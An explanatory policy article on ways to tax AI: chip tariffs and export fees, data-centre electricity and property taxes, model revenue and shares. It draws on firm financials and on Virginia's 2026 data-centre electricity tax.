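# Taxing AI: chips, cloud computing, model revenue, company shares or end use

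## The AI supply chain and the vocabulary of taxation

An AI tax is a tax specifically on building, running or using artificial intelligence. The idea began mostly as an academic argument about "robot taxes" on machines that replace workers, and has since reached legislatures. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to give shares to a public fund.

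Much of the pressure to tax AI comes from how governments now raise money. The Congressional Budget Office expects US payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes only $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI takes over paid work and income shifts from wages to profits, payroll tax revenue falls, and corporate tax revenue may not rise enough to replace it.

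A tax base is what a government taxes, such as sales, profits, shareholdings or electricity use. AI has an unusual number of possible tax bases because several firms each receive part of a customer's payment.

### From chip to customer

Chipmakers, the largest of which is NVIDIA, design the specialised processors that run AI. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models and sell access to them. They need computing power for training, which produces the model, and for inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. Customers pay by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text or data in which companies measure the use of language models.

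Some customers buy AI for final use, meaning they consume it themselves, like a person planning a holiday with a chatbot. When a law firm drafts contracts with the same chatbot, that is business use, because the firm buys the service to produce something else for sale. Value-added taxes, for instance, are designed not to fall on what businesses buy as inputs.

Each firm along the way also has shareholders, who own whatever remains after costs, this year and in every later year.

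In this illustrative example, a business pays a model company $100. The model company pays $60 to a cloud provider and has $45 of other costs, mostly staff and research, so it loses $5. The cloud provider spends $30 on chips and $20 on buildings, power and people, and makes a profit of $10. The chips cost $12 to make, so the chipmaker makes a profit of $18.

| Firm | Sales | Costs | Profit | Tax rate on sales that raises $3 |
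|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | $100 | $60 computing, $45 other | −$5 | 3% |
| Cloud provider | $60 | $30 chips, $20 other | $10 | 5% |
| Chipmaker | $30 | $12 | $18 | 10% |

A government can raise $3 from this chain by taking 3% of the model company's revenue, 5% of the cloud provider's or 10% of chip sales, provided that nobody changes a price or buys less in response. A tax on the model company's profit raises nothing, because the company makes no profit. The chain as a whole is still profitable, since the cloud provider and the chipmaker earn $28 between them, and an ordinary profit tax on those two firms would collect something.

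The 3% levy is a gross receipts tax, a tax on a firm's sales with no deduction for its costs. The firm owes it whether or not it makes a profit. If the model company cannot raise its price, the levy increases its loss from $5 to $8.

An excise tax is a tax on one named good, service or activity, such as the duties on petrol and cigarettes. A legislature can set it as a percentage of the price or as a fixed amount per unit. If the $100 buys ten million tokens, a fixed tax of 30 cents per million tokens raises the same $3 as a 3% tax. If the price of tokens then halves, the fixed tax rises to 6% of the price, while the percentage tax stays at 3% and collects half as much per token. AI prices do fall, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts on its revenue between the second and third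 quarters of 2026 at about $600 million.

### What the firms actually earn

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA made $77.5 billion of operating income (profit before interest and tax) on $115.8 billion of sales, a margin of 67% compared with 60% in the example.

The example sets the cloud provider's profit at 17% of sales, which is too low. Amazon's cloud division earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion in the third quarter, or 39%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Google's earned $11.1 billion on sales of $30.7 billion, or 36%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These figures cover everything the two divisions sell, including storage and databases, so the margin on renting out AI chips could be higher or lower.

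Anthropic's figures are close to those in the example. Its filing to go public, published in October 2026 and amended a week later, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The data firm Sacra puts its computing and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion. For every $100 of sales, then, Anthropic spent about $58 on computing and $45 on everything else, and lost $3.

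Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on what one counts, though. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its third-quarter margin was 15%, excluding pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has recorded. But Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of that loss came from an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. Legislators taxing "profit" would have to choose among these figures.

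OpenAI is much further from breaking even. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or $109 for every $100 of sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the first quarter, its revenue of $5.7 billion more than covered its direct costs of $3.5 billion, which were mainly for inference, but it spent another $8.6 billion on research and development, including training, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The loss came from spending on future models, and a profit tax will collect nothing from OpenAI for as long as it keeps spending at that pace.

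The example is least realistic in its ratio of $30 of chip sales to $100 of model revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion last quarter, while NVIDIA's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, roughly four times as much. Buyers are paying now for chips they will use for years, and many of them run the chips for search, advertising or other companies' models. While the building boom lasts, a chip tax therefore needs a far lower rate than the example implies. A 3% tax on the two model companies' quarterly revenue would raise about $0.8 billion, as would a 0.75% tax on NVIDIA's data-centre sales, though these sales are all worldwide and no single government could tax the whole of them. If the boom ended, the chip base would shrink well before the revenue base did.

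Real payments are also less orderly than the table suggests. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, so the cloud provider often sells the model as well as the computing behind it. Anthropic counts sales through these partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Suppose a marketplace keeps $20 of a $100 sale. Under a 3% revenue tax, a company that reports the full $100 owes $3, and one that reports $80 owes $2.40. Anthropic has also begun in some cases to buy chips itself and put them in data centres that others operate, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A tax on cloud revenue would miss this spending because it never becomes a cloud provider's rental income.

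Shareholdings also cross the layers. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models and owns part of the company, a stake that gave it a $9.5 billion pretax gain in the third quarter of 2025. Shares can be worth a great deal even when a company has no profits, because buyers are paying for profits they expect later. Anthropic sold stock in November 2026 at a price that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened 34% higher and briefly took the value past $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At the offer price, one per cent of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion, nearly as much as its sales for a quarter.

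### Rent, and pay for risk

Economists who want to tax AI without slowing it usually aim at economic rent, which is income above what was needed to attract the investment or effort behind it. For investment, rent is any return above the normal return, which is the minimum risk-adjusted return an investor needs to invest.

Suppose investors need a 10% return. A project that costs $100 and pays back $150 yields $40 of rent, the amount above the $110 they need. If the government takes half the rent, the investor keeps $130 and still wants the project. If the government instead takes half of all profit, a $100 project that pays back $110 leaves the investor with $105, a 5% return, so the investor puts the money elsewhere. In theory, a tax on rent doesn't reduce investment.

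However, high returns after the fact may just be compensation for risk. Suppose a venture costs $100, has a one in ten chance of paying $1,100, and otherwise pays nothing. Its average payoff is $110, which is a normal return, yet anyone who looks only at the winner sees a stake that grew elevenfold. If the government takes half of what the winner earned above $110, the winner keeps $605, the average payoff across all such ventures falls to $60.50, and investors stop funding them. The government could avoid this by paying half of every stake at the start and taking half of every payoff, since investors would then put in $50 for an average of $55. Ordinary corporate taxes offset losses much less generously. A firm that loses money usually has to wait for later profits before its losses reduce its tax, and a firm that fails may never use them.

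By this test, the chipmaker looks most like a collector of rent. NVIDIA's quarterly operating income more than doubled in a year, from $36 billion to $77.5 billion, while its quarterly operating expenses rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion. Its engineers had designed most of the chips it sold before anyone could count on that much demand, so it is hard to believe that all of that income was needed to get them designed. Some of it surely rewards investors who backed the company when its success was uncertain, but an income statement doesn't show how much.

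Cloud providers are harder to judge. A 39% margin on sales is not the same as a 39% return on capital, and these companies use enormous amounts of capital. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent a record $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter and had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months was minus $42.4 billion. Current cloud profits come largely from older data centres, and nobody yet knows what the new ones will earn. There are signs that scarcity is raising prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. That premium may be rent for whoever had spare capacity, but it also gives cloud providers a reason to build more.

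Any rent that model companies earn will come in the future, and the risk they bear is clear. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Tully counted $630 billion of such contracts in the original filing and found that 70% of them could not be cancelled, so Anthropic must pay for those whether or not customers come. If they do come, its profits will look huge, but part of them will be a reward for the risk it took in signing the contracts rather than rent.

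### What the tax is for

A government that could identify rent precisely would still have to decide what the tax was for. In *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, Kravcenko lists the possible goals as raising revenue, redistribution, charging for harm and slowing the replacement of workers, and notes that the choice of tax base determines which of these a tax can achieve.

The goals of raising money and discouraging use conflict most directly. In the example, a 3% levy that the customer barely notices raises $3. A levy high enough to make the business keep its staff raises nothing from that business, so it pays for no retraining, although fewer people then need it. A levy can partly achieve both goals. If a 50% levy drove away half of all such customers, it would prevent half of the automation and raise an average of $25 per original customer. But a finance ministry that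 depends on that revenue has a reason to want the remaining customers to stay.

A tax meant to pay for local harm needs yet another base. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on electricity use would push data centres towards efficiency, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage steadier demand. Neither tax depends much on how profitable the AI is, and the revenue does little for people with higher bills unless it goes back to them.

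If the aim is to reduce the risks of very capable systems, the natural target is training, where new abilities come from. A tax on sales affects training only indirectly. It also misses open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, often without paying the developer. A chip tax would still apply to the hardware used to run these models. Faivre and Cen add that tax revenue could fund the auditors and inspectors whom AI oversight lacks. Paying them requires steady income, which a tax designed to reduce the activity it taxes is poorly suited to provide.

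### The menu, and the positions

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is the fullest catalogue of options, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. It lists ten taxes on data centres and cloud computing, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax or higher taxes on capital gains. The options range from familiar ones, like property tax on data centres, to unfamiliar ones, like a robotaxi tax or legal personhood for AI. Ramzanali does not recommend any single option.

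The "who pays" note beside each group names who sends the money to the government. Incidence refers to who ends up poorer because of a tax, which can be someone else. If the model company responds to a $3 tax by raising its price from $100 to $102, the pass-through, or share of the tax that reaches customers as a higher price, is two-thirds. The company's owners, staff or suppliers bear the remaining dollar.

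An origin tax, such as one on a data centre's electricity, applies where something is produced, while a destination tax applies where the customer is. A digital services tax is a destination tax that a country charges on the gross revenue large digital firms earn from users there. Firms can also move profit between countries without moving any machines, through the transfer prices that one part of a corporate group charges another. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, so there may be no outside sale of those chips from which to judge a fair price.

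There are six positions on taxing AI. Supporters of a chip tax want to tax the part of the supply chain where margins are highest and sellers are few. Those who prefer to tax data centres and cloud computing point out that buildings and electricity meters are easy to find, and that people living nearby already bear some of the costs. A tax on tokens or model revenue, a version of which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, would raise more as AI use grows, even while the companies lose money. Advocates of taxing only final use would tax the same spending through consumption taxes and leave business purchases untaxed. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, would have AI companies pay in stock, so that the public owns a share of any future profits. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, sees no need for a special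 tax, since AI will produce income and consumption, and governments already know how to tax both.

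## The case for taxing AI chips

A government that wants revenue from AI this year has good reason to start with chips, because NVIDIA's margins are wide and the model companies are losing money. It will also have few taxpayers to deal with. NVIDIA and AMD design most of the AI chips on open sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory the chips need.

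Chips are also easy to count because they carry serial numbers and pass through customs. By contrast, Bloomberg Government quotes a warning about token taxes that "it's hard to figure out what one token is". IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* favours taxing the most tangible things in AI development, which are energy, chips and computing time.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) offers a longer-term argument. Its model treats hardware and thinking as complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the model, firms can copy AI software almost instantly onto whatever hardware exists. Once that software can do every essential mental task, thinking becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income going to owners of physical capital, including chips and robots, then rises towards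 100%. The share earned by AI software falls towards zero, leaving less and less for a token tax to collect.

This is a theoretical result, and it depends on full automation. If some essential tasks still need people, capital's share levels off below 100% in the model. The history of ordinary computers also gives reason to doubt that chip income will keep growing. A chart in Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows that computing has earned roughly 3% to 4.5% of American income since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use spread. Chips may therefore provide a large tax base only while they are in short supply.

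### Four instruments

"A chip tax" can mean at least four different things.

| Instrument | What it applies to | Who files | When it falls due | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import tariff | Customs value of chips, or of servers containing them | Importer | Within days of arrival | Goods enter the country |
| Export fee | Price of chips sold abroad | Exporter | At shipment, or when a licence requires | Goods leave the country |
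| Sales or use tax on computer equipment | Price the final buyer pays | Seller, or the buyer if the seller did not collect | With the next regular return, often monthly | A sale, or first use in the state |
| Annual charge on installed chips | Number, computing power or value of chips held on a set date | Owner or data-centre operator | Every year | Possession |

A tariff and a sales tax can raise very different sums from the same chip. In the example from the previous section, a chip costs $12 to make and sells for $30. If the designer imports it from a contract manufacturer for $12, a 10% tariff raises $1.20 and does not tax the designer's $18 profit. If a cloud provider imports the same chip inside a server at the full price, the tariff on the chip raises $3. A 10% sales tax on the final buyer raises $3 in both cases.

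A sales tax normally exempts purchases for resale, so the company that installs the chip pays it and distributors don't. A use tax applies to buyers who purchase equipment elsewhere and bring it in. Many American states have a sales tax broad enough to cover servers but exempt data centres from it. Ramzanali lists this exemption among the tax breaks that have helped to fund the AI boom. In those states, the simplest way to tax chips would be to repeal the exemption.

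Some places also have an annual charge. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, taxes the computer equipment inside them as business property. An annual charge also covers chips that companies such as Google design for their own use and never sell.

Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* distinguishes taxes on the stock of computing equipment from taxes on the flow of computing, such as a charge per hour of processor time. All four instruments in the table tax the stock. The first three tax a chip once, as it moves, and the fourth taxes it for as long as someone owns it.

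### The American share of sales to China

The closest thing to a working tax on AI chips began as an export control. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped NVIDIA from selling Chinese customers its H20 chip, which the company had designed to meet earlier export limits. The administration reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under the new licences.

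By the end of the year the administration was ready to let vetted Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 in exchange for a larger share of the sales. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the bargaining to lawmakers on 1 December 2026. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump asked for 50%, Huang offered 15% and they settled on 25%.

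IPS Journal uses the 15% fee to illustrate how a tax on AI's inputs could work. The fee shows that collecting from two sellers takes little administration. It is a poor model in other ways, because the president negotiated the rate with one of the firms that would pay it, and Congress never voted on it. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Huang called the demand unusual and said NVIDIA would comply with a rule made through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry.

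The legal objection is serious. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996) it struck down a tax on insurance premiums for goods on their way abroad. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998) it rejected a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on the services the government provided. A fee of 15% of revenue looks much like that charge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately forbids the government to charge for processing export licence applications.

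Defenders can reply that a payment a company agrees to make is not a tax, or that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported "from any State". NVIDIA told investors in August 2025 that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had published no rule requiring it.

The 25% arrangement is legally safer because it is formally an import duty, which the Constitution permits. In January 2026, Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China first travel to the United States for independent testing, and the government collects the 25% as they enter. American customs law ordinarily lets importers reclaim a duty when the goods leave again, so the tariff raises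 money only if they can't do so for these chips.

A challenger could still argue that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax. But the companies best placed to sue want the licences, and Huang told lawmakers that the chance to sell in China was "a big gift".

The arrangement cannot have raised much so far. H20 sales stayed negligible after the 2025 deal. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies, but BigGo Finance reports that actual sales have been minimal because both governments control them. If every licensed chip sold for an illustrative price of $25,000, the US government's share would be about $3.6 billion, or roughly 3% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in a single quarter. Since mid-November the administration has tightened its controls again, including on data centres in third countries that sell computing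 to China remotely.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 15% deal on security grounds, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip safer if it is too dangerous to sell to China, and a 25% charge on a chip that is safe to sell mainly gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic ones. The fee makes the most sense for chips in between, where selling carries some risk and refusing has some drawbacks, but it also gives the government a financial reason to approve doubtful sales.

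### Tariffs, and what they leave out

American tariffs have largely exempted the chips that Americans use. Trump imposed tariffs on most imports in April 2025 but soon exempted computers and semiconductors. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* puts imports of the large computers common in data centres at more than $235 billion a year, up 227% since before the launch of ChatGPT, and imports of computer parts at another $67 billion. For the part of 2025 it covers, the exemption saved importers about $8.9 billion at the baseline rate of 10%, or about $19.2 billion at the rates for each country. A 10% tariff on both categories would raise around $30 billion a year if nobody bought less, about 7% of the corporate tax revenue the Congressional Budget Office expects in 2026.

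The Supreme Court struck down those general tariffs in February 2026, ruling that the emergency law behind them did not authorise tariffs. The administration can still tax chip imports under Section 232, but the January 2026 tariff under that law exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and public bodies. In effect, it taxed advanced chips on their way to China but not those staying in the United States.

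That choice makes sense if the aim is to build data centres at home. It also means the American experience offers little evidence of how a broad chip tax would work, because nobody has yet collected one on the chips that most AI runs on.

Countries that make chips, or the machines and memory behind them, have mainly used their tax systems to attract the industry. Since 2023, Taiwan has let large chip firms take 25% of their research spending off their tax bills, subject to a cap. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investment to 20% in 2025. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. It lets companies pay 9% tax on profits from innovation instead of the standard 25.8%.

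These governments collect more ordinary corporate tax as profits from the boom rise. A special levy in Taiwan would apply to chips headed for any country, which no American tariff can do. But it would also give customers a reason to move production to TSMC's factories abroad or to its rivals.

### Jones's argument

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose chart appears above, supports considering a chip tax because of the dangers of AI. In an essay with the same title as his talk, he argues that "weak links" will delay the benefits. A business must complete many tasks to make anything, so automating most of them achieves little while people still do the rest slowly. But damaging one link can break the chain, so an AI that outperforms people at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it makes everyone rich.

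AI companies bear only a small part of such risks, and competition pushes them to move fast. In the talk, Jones estimates how much society should pay to reduce the danger. American regulators value a life saved at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Jones also points out that the United States gave up around 4% of GDP in the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

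From this he concludes that spending a third of one per cent of GDP on safety, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify, and he asks whether to tax GPUs, the main type of AI chip, and use the revenue to subsidise safety work. He concedes that the calculation ignores how well the spending would work. But a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify it. The spending comes to about $300 a year for each American, or $6,000 over twenty years, which is worth paying at these values if it lowers their chance of death by 0.06 percentage points.

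The case for the spending is stronger than the case for funding it with a chip tax. At the current pace of NVIDIA's data-centre sales, raising $100 billion a year would take a tax of about 23% on those sales worldwide, even if demand did not fall. A smaller tax could still help by making large training runs more expensive and funding research. But it would tax every other use of the chips at the same rate, including film recommendation, which poses none of the risks that worry Jones. A chip tax therefore targets risk poorly, and its main advantage is that a government could collect it in practice.

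Jones is on leave from Stanford at The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force* (2026). Under his proposal, Anthropic would pay more for computing and might receive some of the subsidies.

Albrecht objects that taxing computing reduces output, because businesses use computing to make other things. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Future tax policy*, warn that governments choosing among taxes on robots, computing power and tokens without a coherent framework could hinder innovation and still not repair their finances. Jones can answer that reducing some uses of computing is part of his purpose. *Compute Tax* (2026), a blog post, concedes that a tax on GPUs has significant economic costs, but argues that Albrecht is asking about the best tax for normal times. If better taxes were already raising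 nearly all they could, and the government still risked a debt spiral, in which it borrows ever more to pay interest, a costly tax might be preferable to a financial crisis. This argument could justify a GPU tax in such an emergency, but it gives no reason to adopt one now.

### What counts as an AI chip

Any of these taxes needs a definition of the chips it covers, and the obvious one is a performance threshold. American export controls show how poorly thresholds work over time. Regulators multiply a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles, and restrict chips that score above a set level. In 2023 the rules covered NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and the company soon released a slightly slower version for China. Cameron describes the same practice with data-centre chips. A tax threshold would also encourage firms to make slightly slower chips,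 to avoid the tax rather than a ban.

If performance doubles every two years, a gaming card that scores a quarter of the threshold today will reach it in four years. Legislators can raise the threshold regularly, but then older chips are no longer taxed even though they still run AI, and buyers can use many small chips in place of a few big ones.

A tax per unit of performance needs no threshold. At ten cents a unit, the tax on a chip rated at 15,000 units and priced at $30,000 would be $1,500, or 5% of the price. If its successor is rated at 60,000 units and costs $40,000, the tax would be $6,000, or 15%. The rate triples without any change in the law, just as a fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price when tokens get cheaper. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this, but somebody still has to decide which products it covers.

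The other option is to define an AI chip by where it is used. The January 2026 tariff combined both methods, using bands of performance and memory speed to identify chips like the H200 and then exempting particular uses. Defining chips by use is difficult when a seller doesn't know what a customer will do with a chip, or when the customer later changes its plans. This is less of a problem for an annual charge, because an inspector can see which chips are in a data centre. A small exempt allowance would leave out universities and hobbyists without anyone having to judge the design of their processors.

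### A charge at sale or every year

A one-time tax on a chip does not change with what the chip later earns. Suppose a cloud provider buys a chip for $30,000, pays a 10% tax of $3,000, and expects to rent it out for $12,000 a year for five years. The tax is 5% of the expected rental income. If a shortage doubles the rent, the owner collects $120,000 over the five years, and the tax is 2.5% of that. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing, for instance, went to owners of chips already in place.

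A fixed annual charge of $600 raises the same $3,000 over five years and tracks the rent no better. The owner keeps paying if the chip lasts eight years and stops paying if it is scrapped after three. To capture the extra rent from a shortage, the charge would have to depend on the chip's current market value, which would require valuing used processors every year in a thin and volatile market.

An annual charge on chips in use raises steadier revenue than a tax at sale. If companies install a million chips a year and each lasts five years, there are five million in use. When purchases halve for a year, a tax at sale loses half its revenue, but an annual charge loses only a tenth. An annual charge also covers chips bought before the law passed, whereas buyers can avoid a new tax at sale by stocking up before it starts. But owners who bought chips under the old rules would have a fair complaint,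 and investors might worry that the government would tax other investments after they were made.

A tax at sale is also easier to administer than an annual charge, because the government would need only the books of a handful of sellers. An annual charge requires a register of who holds each chip and where, which must be updated whenever chips are resold and would miss smuggled chips.

Growiec and colleagues discuss a third possibility, selling permits before anyone builds the hardware. In this scheme, which comes from Larsen and colleagues' *Plan A*, governments cap the total production of computing power and robots, auction tradable permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues judge this harder to evade than a tax on existing machines because the government collects the money before the machines are built, though it relies on countries agreeing to the cap and monitoring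 the places where the machines operate. Governments would also choose the number of chips and let the auction set the permit price, whereas with a tax they choose the price and companies decide how many chips to buy.

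## The case for taxing data centres and cloud computing

Most AI chips end up in data centres, which are much harder to hide than the chips. A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection and cannot open without local permits. The utility already measures the site's electricity use every month. An owner who has spent billions of dollars on a site has little reason to move it, so the government can expect to tax it again the next year, though a tax may still affect where the owner builds next.

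Data centres also harm people who get little from them. They make noise, use scarce water and take up land near cities that might have gone to housing. They can raise other people's electricity bills too. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many neighbouring states, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its price for this rose 833% in one year, and the American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class* names AI data centres as one cause. A tax on data centres can be set higher where they do more harm, whereas a tax on chips is the same wherever the chips are used.

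However, regulators can address the grid costs more precisely than a tax would. From January 2027, Virginia's largest electricity customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60% of the generation, whether or not they use it. Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, has also ordered the utility Dominion Energy to find a way to charge data centres directly for transmission lines, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). These charges benefit other customers without the legislature having to pass a rebate. The case for an additional tax therefore rests on the revenue it would raise and on harms that are not utility costs, such as noise.

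### Five possible tax bases

An illustrative data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts and holds 60,000 AI chips. The building cost $1 billion. The chips and other computer equipment cost $3 billion and last five years. Renting out the computing brings in $1.2 billion a year.

| Tax base | Amount | Illustrative rate | Average yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 876 million kilowatt-hours a year | 1.1 cents | $9.6 million |
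| Equipment purchases | $3 billion every five years | 6% | $36 million |
| Building | $1 billion | 1% a year | $10 million |
| Operator's gross receipts | $1.2 billion a year | 2% | $24 million |
| Computing | 526 million chip-hours a year | 5 cents | $26 million |

Electricity is the easiest base to measure, and it tracks the strain on the grid reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the value of the computing. An electricity tax takes the largest share of revenue from computing that earns the least per kilowatt-hour. The data centre earns about $1.37 per kilowatt-hour, so a tax of 1.1 cents takes 0.8% of its revenue. The same tax would take 11% of the revenue of a bitcoin mine that earned 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

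A sales tax on equipment tracks spending more closely, because equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre. But its revenue, like that of a chip tax at sale, depends on the building boom.

An advantage of property tax is that the revenue goes to the local government, which has to deal with the data centres' noise and traffic. Loudoun County, whose property tax covers computer equipment, expects data centres to bring in $1.3 billion this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Assessors usually write down the value of computers quickly, so a county that relies on this revenue needs companies to keep replacing them.

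Gross receipts rise when computing is scarce and expensive, an increase that the other tax bases mostly do not capture. However, a company that uses its own data centre has no receipts from it to tax. The Cato Institute (2026) also points out that a tax that ignores costs can exceed a low-margin operator's entire profit.

### What states give away

Virginia is one of many states that exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. To qualify, a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the prevailing wage. At the 6% sales tax rate in northern Virginia, the exemption on $150 million of equipment is worth $9 million, or $180,000 a job. If the company buys $3 billion of equipment and still creates only 50 jobs, the exemption is worth $3.6 million a job.

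The cost of Virginia's data centre tax exemption has grown with the data centre boom. The state's legislative auditors put it at $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2025, companies made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). Estimates of the tax forgone that year run from $1.6 billion to nearly $2 billion. The higher figure matches the full 6% rate, which includes local and regional taxes.

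Texas exempts electricity as well as equipment. Its comptroller first expected the exemption to cost $130 million in fiscal 2025, but less than two years later raised the estimate to about $1 billion. Legislators had set no cap on the exemption, so its cost depended on how much companies bought.

Supporters of Virginia's tax exemption for data centres argue that they bring in other tax revenue that offsets part of its cost. In 2024, Virginia's auditors estimated that the state got back 48 cents for each dollar it gave up. By November 2026 their estimate was 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Both figures count only state revenue and leave out local property tax, so the exemption looks better for Loudoun County than for the state.

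A state that repeals its exemption alone risks losing construction to states that keep theirs. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposes to end this competition with a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local incentive a data centre receives (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). An incentive would then move money from the state to the federal government and leave the company no better off, so states would have no reason to offer one.

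The federal government also gives technology companies large tax breaks. Ramzanali puts the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA at $75 billion in 2025, though this covers their whole businesses, not only data centres.

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and a dispute over their sales-tax exemption delayed its 2026 budget for months. In February the state Senate proposed ending the exemption, which would have raised more than $1 billion. The House of Delegates wanted to extend it with restrictions, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) called this the biggest tax disagreement between the two chambers. The dispute was among Democrats, who controlled both chambers and the governor's office. Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that repeal would break a promise to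 the industry.

In June, with the budget due by the end of the month, both chambers changed their proposals. Both new plans kept the exemption, but the House plan ordered a study and the Senate plan added a yearly fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centres' diesel generators. According to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026), Senate staff expected the fee to raise $582 million in its first fiscal year and $1.2 billion in its second. An electricians' union that supported the exemption warned that the fee could hurt the industry as much as repealing the exemption would.

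The compromise was a tax on electricity. It passed as part of the budget on 22 June, by 23 votes to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House, and Spanberger signed it on 30 June. The Senate dropped its demand for repeal, and the House its demand for environmental standards. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, told reporters that she "didn't love" the deal, according to News From The States. The industry had long defended its incentives by threatening to leave. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that Senate Democrats bet the threat had weakened, because other states were also considering restrictions.

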